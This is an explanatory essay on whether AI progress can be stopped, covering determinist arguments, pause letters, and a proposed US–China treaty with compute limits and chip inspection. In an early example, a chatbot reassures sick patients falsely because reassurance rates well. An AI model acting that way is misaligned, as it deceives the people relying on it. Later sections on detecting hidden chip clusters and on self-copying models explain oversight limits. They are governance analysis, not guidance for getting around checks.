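# Whether AI progress is inevitable, and whether safety research alone can keep its uses beneficial

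## What the argument claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as answering questions, writing programs or reading X-rays. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These models have improved quickly, and people inside and outside the companies disagree about whether anyone should slow the work down and whether anyone could. One common position is that nobody can stop AI, so the sensible course is to steer it toward good uses through safety research. Safety research here means technical work to make AI systems behave as intended, resist misuse, and become easier to understand and test. It doesn't include law, business policy or treaties, and much of the dispute is about what those could do instead.

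Some opponents of this position hold that governments can halt or slow AI, as they have halted or slowed other technologies. Others think the pace of technical progress matters less than who uses AI, for what purpose and for what reward.

### The steps, and the gaps between them

The argument runs as follows.

1. AI development will continue whatever any of us does.
2. So effort to stop it is wasted.
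3. Safety research can change how AI behaves.
4. So safety research is how to keep AI's uses beneficial.

The move from "development will continue" to "effort to stop it is wasted" needs an extra premise, that delay is worth nothing. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make one of the strongest cases for inevitability in *The future of AI is already written*, which they wrote for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers only "delay the inevitable". Even if they are right, another day would give a town on the valley floor time to move its people and belongings. Whether a delay is worth having depends on how long it lasts, what is lost by waiting and what people do with the time.

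Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people miss this because they treat any force above zero as unlimited, so that "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". She calls this a bad mental habit but grants that her diagnosis may be unfair.

The argument also depends on how much its first step takes to be fixed. Barnett and colleagues expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and "in roughly the same way", whatever it chooses now. If the way were fixed too, safety researchers would be wasting their effort, as would everyone who wants to stop AI. Barnett and colleagues themselves favour acceleration rather than safety research. They think the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about, and they close by inviting software engineers to apply for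 jobs. Luke Drago's reply, *Technocalvinism*, summarises their message as joining the people you cannot beat. So belief in inevitability can lead to acceleration just as easily as to caution. Anyone who argues from inevitability to safety research has to hold that AI's arrival is fixed but its character is still open. That position is coherent. People could still choose whether to put lead in petrol, for example, even though cars were probably inevitable by 1900.

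The conclusion about safety research also depends on three assumptions. The first, that the only options are stopping development and doing safety research, is false, because a government can leave the pace of development alone and still decide who may sell a diagnostic model and who is liable when it errs. The second is that developers will adopt what researchers find before the models in question are in wide use. The third is that a model's behaviour determines whether its uses do good.

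### One chatbot, several different problems

An AI model's *capability* is what it can do, whether or not it is allowed to do it or tends to. Its *alignment* is how well its aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. A chatbot that answers patients' questions about their symptoms would be capable but poorly aligned if it could distinguish probable pneumonia from a bad cold using a few typed sentences, but told anxious patients they were fine because patients rate reassuring answers highly.

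*Misuse* is harm that a person does with a system that works as designed. For example, someone might ask the chatbot which symptoms to describe to a doctor in order to get opioids, and receive an accurate answer. A *deployment choice* is a decision about who gets the model, for which uses, with which limits, at what price and under whose supervision. One hospital has the chatbot draft replies that a nurse checks, another uses it to replace the night nurse, and an insurer buys the same model to look for grounds to refuse claims. The *incentive*, meaning whatever makes one choice more rewarding than another, differs in each case, but the model may be doing exactly what its user wants in all three. Safety researchers could make the model honest with the insurer's staff about how many refused patients will get worse, but they could not make the insurer care about those patients.

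Safety research and deployment choices overlap. Training a model to refuse requests for help with fraud is safety research, but a company makes a deployment choice when it decides to sell the version with that training, even though it loses some customers. A frontier developer also makes a deployment choice when it uses a new model internally before anyone outside the company has seen it.

### Four meanings of "inevitable"

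People who call AI inevitable may have any of these claims in mind:

- **Eventual arrival:** somebody will build advanced AI at some point.
- **Arrival on schedule:** somebody will build it at roughly the time that present trends suggest.
- **No lone veto:** no single company or country can prevent it.
- **No collective brake:** no coalition of companies or governments can slow it or redirect it.

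Only the claim that people cannot act together to slow or stop AI would make effort against it pointless. Most of the evidence people offer supports one of the other claims.

The claim that a technology will eventually arrive is the easiest to defend and gives the least guidance. Barnett and colleagues concede that societies may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, but they think humans cannot permanently give up one that brings quick and overwhelming advantages. Human cloning looks like a counterexample. They answer that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible and that its advantages would take many decades to show. That reply is fair, but it makes the claim hard to test, since any ban still in force can be counted as a temporary delay.

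In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) study people who expect AI to transform society. They distinguish a strong version of that belief, that the transformation is certain, from a weak one, that it is likely. Their example of the weak version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set two conditions in 2009: that current trends in technology continue, and that superintelligence, or machine intelligence far beyond that of humans, is feasible. Bostrom thought both would probably hold but that nobody could guarantee either in advance. Recent progress has made both conditions look more likely, but not certain.

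Even if advanced AI is bound to arrive eventually, its timing depends on money, chips and staff, and people decide where those go. Grace counts several things as slowing AI down. Overall progress could slow, for instance because funding fell. Researchers could move from work that leads more directly to dangerous systems to work that does not. Or they could halt certain kinds of work until they had strong confidence in its safety. Each would change the timing of advanced AI, and none requires that it never arrive.

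The claim that one company cannot stop AI progress by quitting rests on competition. Fisher and Severini trace it to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, who argued in 1993 that superintelligent machines would bring such gains that people would do anything to be first. If he was right, a company that quits mostly gives its place to a rival. But the phrase "whatever any of us does" blurs what one of us can do alone with what all of us can do together. A city can reduce traffic by charging for its roads, even though one driver staying home would not clear a jam. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) separates the two cases in its discussion of restraint, a decision not to develop or use a technology that someone had reason to want. People doubt individual and collective restraint for different reasons, so a good answer to one doubt may not resolve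 the other. They doubt that anyone will hold back alone, because that would mean giving up advantages. They doubt that a group will hold back, because its members would have to negotiate, monitor and enforce a ban on a fast-moving technology with both civilian and military uses.

The strongest claims that AI progress is inevitable rest on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that societies adapt to it more than they direct it. Nir Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, rejects this view and points out that companies selling AI profit when customers think it unavoidable. They do, but the claim could still be true. Fisher and Severini raise a more awkward problem, which is that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first. Governments and companies that expect every agreement to slow AI to fail will race, which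 gives agreements a reason to fail, so the belief that nobody can slow AI is partly self-fulfilling.

### Three meanings of "through safety research"

The claim about safety research can also mean several things. Someone may mean that safety research is *sufficient*, so that if the technical work succeeds, AI's uses will be beneficial whatever happens in law, business or diplomacy. A weaker claim is that safety research *matters more than anything else*, though other things must also go right. A third claim, weaker still and different in kind, is that safety research is the *best use of the next hour or dollar*. That depends on who has the hour and how much others are already spending. A machine-learning engineer may do the most good on a safety team even if legislation matters more overall, but a senator almost certainly would not. This third claim could also be true even if the inevitability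 claim is entirely false, since AI that societies can slow down still needs to be safe.

Few writers claim outright that safety research alone is enough. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the frontier developer Anthropic, describes humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as "inevitable", and he also calls for both government action and voluntary steps by companies. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith lists three "security factors": safety progress (the ability to develop new levels of capability safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast the danger), and capability restraint (the ability to steer development or hold it back when necessary). His inclusion of the last two implies that safety progress is not enough by itself. Carlsmith later wrote a separate essay about restraint, *On restraining AI development for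 the sake of safety*, in which he notes that he works at Anthropic and speaks only for himself.

Most people who suggest that safety research alone is enough do so unintentionally. They say that AI is unstoppable and that research will make it safe, but mention no other measures, so listeners reasonably conclude that none are needed.

### From relinquishment to pacing

The dispute predates today's models. In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired magazine. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) and robotics, including intelligent robots that he thought possible by 2030. He worried most that such creations might copy themselves. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons largely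 in their own laboratories. The new technologies also relied on knowledge rather than on a material that has to be mined, such as uranium.

Joy rejected technical defences because he thought they would not be ready in time and might be as dangerous as the threat. A nanotechnological immune system for the planet, for example, could attack the living world it was meant to protect. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he wrote, by which he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, based on the reasoning that such weapons take great effort to create but little to copy. He expected verification to be hard but possible. It would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, in industries that guard their trade secrets,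 and scientists willing to report violations despite the personal consequences.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) answered Joy within months in *Promise and Peril*, which contains most of the modern argument for steering. He called nanotechnology the inevitable result of a long trend toward smaller machines. He argued that giving up whole fields would be economic suicide and would drive the work underground, where terrorists might end up with a monopoly on the expertise. Yet he accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building devices that can replicate in the natural environment, and he wanted regulators and police surveillance alongside technical defences. He said he and Joy differed over how broad a relinquishment was feasible and desirable. Brown and Duguid gave an early version of the deployment view in *Don't Count Society Out*, where they complained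 that such forecasts too often leave out the setting in which people develop and deploy a technology.

The next famous call to stop was about AI alone. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, has gathered 31,810 signatures. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, with a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. They did not ask for an end to AI development in general, and they wanted safety research as well as a pause. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to check, while policymakers worked on new regulators, liability for harm, tracking of large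 computing resources and public money for safety research. The developers went on training. In September 2025 the same institute published a shorter statement asking for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it.

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", a line the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted with dismay in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was asking for slower growth in capabilities, without a halt, so that safety work can keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within nine hours.

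People can agree that slower AI progress would be better and still disagree about whether anyone can slow it and whether slowing it would be enough. Views differ on four questions. Have societies ever given up technologies they had strong reasons to want? Can competing companies and countries hold back when each stands to gain by going ahead? Does safety research lower overall risk, or do developers use the added safety to build and release more dangerous systems sooner? How much does the good or harm a model does depend on who deploys it and what they are paid to do with it?

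## The case that AI development cannot be stopped

Barnett and colleagues think AI developers have no real choice between building agents that take over whole jobs and building tools that help the people already doing them, though many developers believe they do. They argue that agents will be so much more useful that somebody will build them, no matter how many companies would rather sell tools. Their argument starts with how earlier inventions arrived.

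### From lenses to automated workers

Nobody could have invented the telescope before people knew how to grind lenses, or electric lighting before they could generate electricity. Barnett and colleagues call this structure of prerequisites the "tech tree", a term from strategy games. They hold that people discover the tree rather than design it.

As evidence, they point to inventors who, without knowing of each other, made the same invention at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passing a current through it, a method still used today. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain that April. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a US patent application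 for a telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice that Gray meant to apply for a patent on a nearly identical one. Barnett and colleagues also quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought such coincidences were the "dominant pattern" in science and that discoveries made only once needed explaining.

They add that invention follows quickly once it becomes possible. They estimate from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

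Barnett and colleagues also cite similarities between societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, his ancestors and theirs had lived apart for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities in rectangular grids, used the number zero, paid with currency and kept standing armies. Barnett and colleagues compare this to the eye, which evolved separately in vertebrates and in the group that includes octopuses, yet works much like a camera in both. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society facing that problem will tend to find.

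Barnett and colleagues then argue that bans fail when nothing else works about as well as the banned technology. A country can give up nuclear power because it can burn gas instead, but they think governments have failed to suppress nuclear weapons and strong encryption, which have no good substitute. They see AI as the extreme case because a machine could in principle do any task. AI could therefore raise productivity almost everywhere, and a country that refused it would soon fall far behind.

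They conclude from the same reasoning that nobody will be able to stop at building tools. A person still has to use a better vacuum cleaner in every room, but once a company builds a robot that cleans by itself, a factory can make a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms without people.

### Why the pattern might continue

Past examples can't show that the pattern will hold for AI unless something keeps producing it. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives the most careful statement of the general claim, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He reasons that underfunding a line of research only delays the capability it would produce, because scientists may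 reach that capability by another route, or general advances may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or a capability might depend on a single technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues. A permanent, successful ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second. So nobody can use the conjecture to prove that such a ban would fail, because anyone who accepts the conjecture has already assumed the ban would fail.

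The conjecture also gives no timeline. Bostrom allows that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might come at a very different time, or there might be only a slow trickle of invention instead. He adds that people who obtain a capability may use it in various ways or not use it at all.

Bostrom's conjecture gives no reason why people would adopt a technology they would rather not adopt, but the political scientist Allan Dafoe offers one. He published the idea in 2015 and explained it again in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Opponents of determinism sometimes say that a technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through".

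Suppose ten neighbouring states learn of a new machine, and nine dislike what it would do to their way of life. The tenth adopts it and grows richer and better armed. The others must then adopt it too or lose trade and territory to the tenth. Eventually every surviving state uses the machine. Such competition rewards whatever helps a society compete, whether or not it improves people's lives. Dafoe mentions farming, after which the typical person's health and welfare probably declined for a very long time. His main example is Japan, which by his account gave up firearms for some two centuries, until American steamships with cannon arrived in 1853.

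One difficulty is that wars are rare, and most people who adopt a technology aren't thinking about invasion. Dafoe answers that people anticipate competition. Governments can foresee losing a war without fighting one, just as aircraft designers can test a wing in a wind tunnel without crashing a plane. He thinks this is why historians who study inventions close up see only people with ideas and interests, and conclude that determinism is a myth. He compares them to scientists who study how wind and thrown stones make waves, and who laugh at a colleague for noticing that the water rises when the moon is overhead. He concedes that his explanation is hard to distinguish from a rival one, in which an ideology of capitalism or military greatness drives the same behaviour.

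Dafoe also argues that an AI breakthrough can't come before the necessary computing power exists, and is unlikely to come much later. Researchers had some of the basic ideas for training neural networks long before those ideas were much use, because computing cost too much. Once computing is cheap enough for any doctoral student to run experiments, somebody will probably find the next breakthrough.

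Effective accelerationists, an online movement that began in 2022, draw a similar conclusion from physics. They think the laws of thermodynamics favour systems that capture and use more energy, that intelligence and markets are such systems, and that resisting their growth is futile and wrong. Even if they are right about the physics, it doesn't establish when advanced AI will arrive, and it gives no reason to think that its arrival would be good.

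### What independent invention shows

If Bell's lawyer had not reached the patent office, Americans would still have had the telephone, probably under Gray's patent. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a technology doesn't depend on one person, but much weaker evidence that nobody could have prevented it, because independent inventors still depend on the same conditions. A law against telephones, for example, would have stopped both Bell and Gray or neither. Both men also worked under a patent law that promised the winner a monopoly. Western Union, the telegraph company that owned the rights to Gray's design, spent years in a legal dispute with Bell's company that cost millions of dollars, according to the industrial historian Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025).

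Multiple invention seems to be rare in ordinary research, although Potter, like Merton, thinks it is common. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy points out that lists of famous coincidences show only that they can happen, and he reviews attempts to measure how often they do. Biologists record nearly all the protein structures they work out in a single database, and more than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of the proteins there. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies a similar figure, about 2.5% of projects. Among successful US patent applications, the share was around 0.02%.

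Clancy uses the higher figures to estimate how likely an idea is to stay unpublished after a researcher drops it. If somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54% to 67%.

Determinists have two good answers. First, researchers usually stop working on a problem when they hear that someone has solved it, so many discoveries that look unique would otherwise have had a second discoverer. Second, the average paper is a poor guide to AI. Clancy himself concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and thousands of well-funded researchers think advanced AI will be big. So losing one laboratory probably wouldn't delay an important AI method for long.

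The claim that invention follows quickly is weaker. The ingredients of the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Potter, in another passage quoted by (Roughly) Daily, suspects that such delays are common. The delay before GPT-4 was only two years, partly because of choices that Drago lists in his reply to Barnett and colleagues. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy would have been more profitable, and donors who expected no return promised OpenAI a billion dollars. Drago thinks that decisions like these brought general-purpose AI decades closer. That figure is a guess, but even a difference of two or three years would mean that the timing was not fixed.

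The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish also doesn't show that technologies arrive on a fixed schedule. Drago points out that Mesoamericans knew about the wheel and put it on children's toys but built no carts, although the Maya had a nearly straight paved road more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts. Whatever the reason, by 1519 people in Europe and Asia had been using wheeled vehicles for roughly five thousand years.

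A determinist can reply that the Spanish then brought the wheel, and that the Aztecs suffered what Dafoe's mechanism predicts for a society without its competitors' tools. This is a strong reply, but it leaves open how long a technology will take to arrive. A delay one-hundredth as long as the wheel's would give governments fifty years to prepare for advanced AI.

Dafoe's mechanism requires that at least one competitor adopt the technology, that the technology benefit that competitor, and that the resulting pressure reach everyone else, and any of these conditions could fail. If all the competitors hold back together, nobody gets the head start that forces the others to follow. If the first country to build a very powerful AI system loses control of it, that country may gain nothing worth copying. Dafoe also accepts that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era, and that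 the world shares much more of a common culture than it did a century ago, which could change how the selection works. He thinks the pressure persists, and he is surely right that warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence governments.

### When one developer leaves

Many AI researchers encounter the inevitability argument as a personal claim that if they quit, somebody else will do the work. How true this is depends on *replaceability*, the share of a person's or company's lost contribution that others would replace.

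Suppose a frontier developer closes and, if nobody took over its work, the next major advance would come eight months late. Rivals hire most of its engineers and rent its chips, making up six of the eight months. The developer was therefore 75% replaceable, and its exit delays the advance by two months.

A two-month delay is a small effect, but counting it as zero is the habit that Grace criticises. If 3,000 safety researchers are working, they get an extra 500 researcher-years before the advance arrives. Patients also wait two months longer for any drug the new model would have helped to find. And if the company that closed was more careful than the one that replaces it as the leader, its exit may do more harm than good despite the delay. Anyone deciding whether to leave has to estimate these effects, and believing that AI can't be stopped doesn't help them do so.

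The effect of several exits also can't be reliably estimated from the effect of one. Suppose there are five such developers. When one closes, the other four can absorb its staff and customers. If all five stop, nobody can make up the lost months until newcomers have raised money and built data centres, so the delay would probably be much longer than five times two months. Even if no single company can stop AI, it therefore doesn't follow that AI cannot be stopped. The business news site Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay as arguing that the prize is too attractive for anyone inside the race to be trusted to slow it down. Even if that is right about the companies, a government is in a different position because it can set the same rule for all of them, although it has rivals abroad.

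Even if full automation will eventually happen, pursuing it now needs a separate argument. Barnett and colleagues argue that it would bring medical cures that greatly extend billions of lives, so each year of delay would deprive people of those cures. But this would be a reason to hurry even if AI were easy to stop. The argument also depends on how likely a rushed AI system is to do serious harm, and the history of the telephone provides no evidence about that.

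### Predestination and its critics

Drago calls the view he attacks "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved and who will be damned. He thinks the modern version also serves as an excuse, since people who believe the outcome is settled need not feel responsible for helping to produce it. Barnett and colleagues could answer that they need no excuse, because they think full automation will be good. A researcher who expects AI to do great harm and builds it anyway would find Drago's complaint harder to answer. Such a researcher may make less difference if someone else would have done the same work, but has still chosen to do it.

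Drago also accuses Barnett and colleagues of changing their claim halfway through. They first say that technologies emerge almost spontaneously when the conditions are right, but later say this only of technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago thinks this makes their view impossible to refute, because they can say of any abandoned technology that its advantages must not have been decisive. The charge is fair against anyone who judges a technology's advantages by whether it spread, but a determinist can avoid it by judging them beforehand. Barnett and colleagues already say that AI offers such advantages, so their view would clearly be wrong if governments held AI back for fifty years.

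Drago's best evidence that people can steer technology is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported solar and wind power until these could compete with coal. He also cites the Apollo programme, in which the US government paid for technology that the market wouldn't have produced for decades. A determinist might answer that competition decided both cases, since solar power spread because it became cheap and rivalry with the Soviet Union drove Apollo. Dafoe suspects that early choices set a technology's path less often than people claim, because the path taken was usually the most practical one anyway.

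A more serious problem for Drago is that in both cases people sped a technology up, which one rich government can do alone. Holding a technology back requires everyone who could build it to refrain, or someone who can force them to. His examples do show that people can choose when and in what order to invent things, which refutes the claim that AI must arrive on schedule. But they are much weaker evidence that rivals could agree to wait.

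Drago also finds it odd that people who think the future is fixed work so hard to bring it about. Karl Marx called the workers' revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start it, and Calvin preached to people whose fate he thought God had already decided. Drago says that anyone who truly believed a cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything for it. This goes too far, because an investor can be certain that a railway will reach a town and still want to build it, either to own it or to have it sooner.

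Barnett and colleagues, though, want engineers to join them and bring about full automation "sooner". If engineers can hasten it by joining, they can also slow it by staying away, at least a little. Drago thinks the effect could be larger, because so few people can do this work that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and was turned down.

Another reply to Barnett and colleagues is that they treat humanity's ability to act together as if it could never improve. People have built courts, treaties and international agencies that their ancestors would have thought impossible. Better tools for forecasting, negotiation and inspection, some of them made with AI, might let countries steer technology in ways they can't today. A determinist can accept all of this and still doubt that it will happen in time, because such institutions usually take generations to build and AI companies expect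 transformative systems within years. This may be the determinist's best answer, but it also makes delay more valuable, since each extra year gives countries more time to build those institutions.

### Whether the belief makes itself true

Fisher and Severini's worry that people who expect a race will start one fits Dafoe's mechanism well. If governments respond to wars they only imagine, they will respond the same way to an imagined race. A minister who wrongly believes that a rival country is about to build a decisive AI system will approve the same crash programme as a minister who is right, and the rival's ministers will then have a real programme to respond to.

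Dotson (2015) examines how citizens come to believe that a technology is unavoidable, and traces such beliefs partly to the experiences and constraints of their lives. Someone whose employer, bank and children's school have all introduced new software without asking may well conclude that nobody ever decides whether to adopt a technology.

Dafoe responded to a version of this charge in his interview with 80,000 Hours. Critics say that describing advanced AI as inevitable deprives citizens of the chance to imagine something different. He replied that people who want to shape history need an accurate picture of what is possible, so that they can put their effort where it will have a lasting effect and not where the system will offset it. That is sensible advice, but pessimists need an accurate picture too. If a government wrongly thinks a treaty is impossible, it may never try to negotiate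 one, while a campaigner who makes the opposite mistake wastes some years of work.

Determinists can also point out that a self-fulfilling belief may be correct. When depositors expect a bank to fail, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails, so those who hurried were right. If one depositor were persuaded to be more hopeful, she would only lose her savings. Similarly, a company that slowed down because it hoped its rivals would too might fall behind. Governments largely ended bank runs by insuring deposits, which changed all the depositors' expectations at once. They could do this only because they didn't accept that runs were inevitable.

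An agreement among AI developers to stop would be harder to sustain than deposit insurance. Deposit insurance prevents bank runs because people who are sure their money is safe have no reason to rush to withdraw it, but a company that is sure its rivals have stopped might see its best chance to get ahead.

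## The case that development can be halted or slowed by governments

Grace thinks the economic forces behind new technology are weaker than most people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed what a mould did to bacteria in 1928, and bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930, yet nobody seriously tried to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939. This delay happened without anyone trying to hold the drug back. When regulators do try, the delay can be much longer. By Grace's account, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban slowed the vaccines, though it may have been a terrible mistake.

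AI also depends on things that governments can make scarcer or more expensive. If the price of computing doubles, a developer with a fixed budget can train on only half as much. Grace suggests regulating the production and trade of chips, among other measures. She thinks regulators could slow AI without understanding it well, because obstructing something takes much less knowledge than making it work. That is true, but a clumsy rule might slow only the developers who obey it, or slow safety research as much as everything else.

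Grace argues that even a short delay could be worth a lot. One extra year gives the world eight billion more person-years, and only a tiny part of that time needs to be spent usefully. Public opinion can also change fast, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020, so campaigners who win one year may go on to win several more. But if safety researchers learn most from studying advanced models, a government that can slow AI only once might do better to wait until the models are nearly dangerous. Grace thinks this could go either way, but she tentatively guesses that slowing AI is a good idea.

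### A treaty to stop

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reject waiting, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. They think the treaty would have worked technically if governments had adopted it at the time of writing, November 2025, but admit that the political will did not exist.

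The treaty limits the number of computing operations that go into training a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can measure that before training it, whereas inspectors can count operations. The treaty has these thresholds:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer shows inspectors its code and data, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
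| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from before the treaty which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, exceeded it. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Anyone could download many of these, so governments could not take them back. The treaty instead prohibits using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further, so people could keep using the old models but could not improve them much.

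To stop secret training, governments would have 120 days to move every large group of chips into declared data centres. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because of how long training would take on so few chips. Running at half their top speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations in a week and the upper threshold of 10²⁴ in two years. The owner of a small cluster could therefore cheat on the lower threshold quite easily, but would take much longer to reach the upper one.

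Companies would keep their chips and could go on serving customers with existing models. Inspectors would have to check that the chips were running those models, not training new ones. They could use cameras, measure electricity use, or repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow network cables, because with 2025 methods chips have to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one. Built-in monitoring that a hostile government could not easily defeat might take another two to five years to develop, so at first inspectors would need to be on site.

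The treaty's most drastic part restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. Where it prohibits work outright, it also forbids funding, teaching or publishing that work. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. The United States and China would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think that without them, better methods would soon make the limits on computing useless.

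### Finding the chips

The plan is plausible only because so few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants support the process that most AI chips use. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest patterns on those processors, and two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory the processors need. Inspectors at these few sites could record each new chip and track it to a declared data centre. China is building its own supply chain, which would add more sites to inspect, though the treaty needs China's consent anyway.

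Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Scher and colleagues think nobody could hide a data centre with 100,000 H100s, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 would be quite difficult. A government that expected the treaty could also buy chips and hide them before inspections began.

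Another objection is that a halt would make the eventual jump larger. Factories would keep producing chips during the halt, so a country that left the treaty could use all of them at once. At the speed assumed above, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in under three hours and 10²⁶ in twelve days. Within two weeks, the world might go from models at the limit to models trained with a hundred times as much computing, with no intermediate models to learn from.

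For this reason, the treaty lets its governing council cap chip production. If the halt ended by agreement, governments could also raise the threshold in small steps. Neither measure would help much if the treaty suddenly collapsed. Destroying the chips and the factories would help more, since a country might then need a decade or longer to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also deprive people of the AI they already use. Their plan depends on other countries noticing a breakout and stopping it within days or weeks.

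### How governments could lose the option

Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks which events would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. He works at MIRI and is not the Barnett who wrote for Mechanize. He identifies fifteen such developments and sorts them into four groups:

| Group | What could happen | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments lose track of old or new chips, or somebody defeats the monitoring | None |
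| Training thresholds | Developers learn to train on scattered computers or with far less computing, or research limits fail | Better algorithms; new approaches to AI, including running models for longer to get better answers |
| Dangerous models | Somebody trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model, or releases one that can survive and copy itself without human help | All three |
| Politics | Societies come to depend on AI, companies lobby, countries refuse inspectors or will not enforce the rules, or alliances shift | None |

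Governments could search for missing chips or replace a leader who refuses inspections, but they can't make researchers forget a method or be sure of getting rid of a model. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, and the largest downloadable models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive. A company could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still have no way to prove it to a rival government. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model, including one that is dangerous only because it could do the research to build a worse one. Tracking human researchers would achieve little once AI systems could do their work.

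Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. That uncertainty could justify restrictions at almost any time, including years too early, so it matters how burdensome early action would be. His recommendations impose a fairly light burden. He wants governments to track chips, fit new ones with devices that report their location, steer small buyers toward renting, and make developers report what their models can do. None of these measures would halt development, and a government that never expects to want a halt could still use them to catch smugglers.

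### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Algorithmic progress is the most predictable of Barnett's irreversible changes. He cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by between 3 and 60 times a year. Scher and colleagues use the lowest figure, while researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind put it at about six in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, a hundredfold fall takes ln 100 ÷ ln *r* years:

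| Fall per year | Time for a hundredfold fall | Time for a ten-thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

If a dangerous model took 10²⁶ operations to train, the training would occupy 10,000 H100 chips for about four months, and intelligence agencies could probably find that many chips in one place. If the number of operations needed fell by a factor of 100, 100 chips could do the job in the same time, and the agencies would struggle to find them. If it fell by a factor of 10,000, one chip would be enough, and no government could inspect every room that might contain one.

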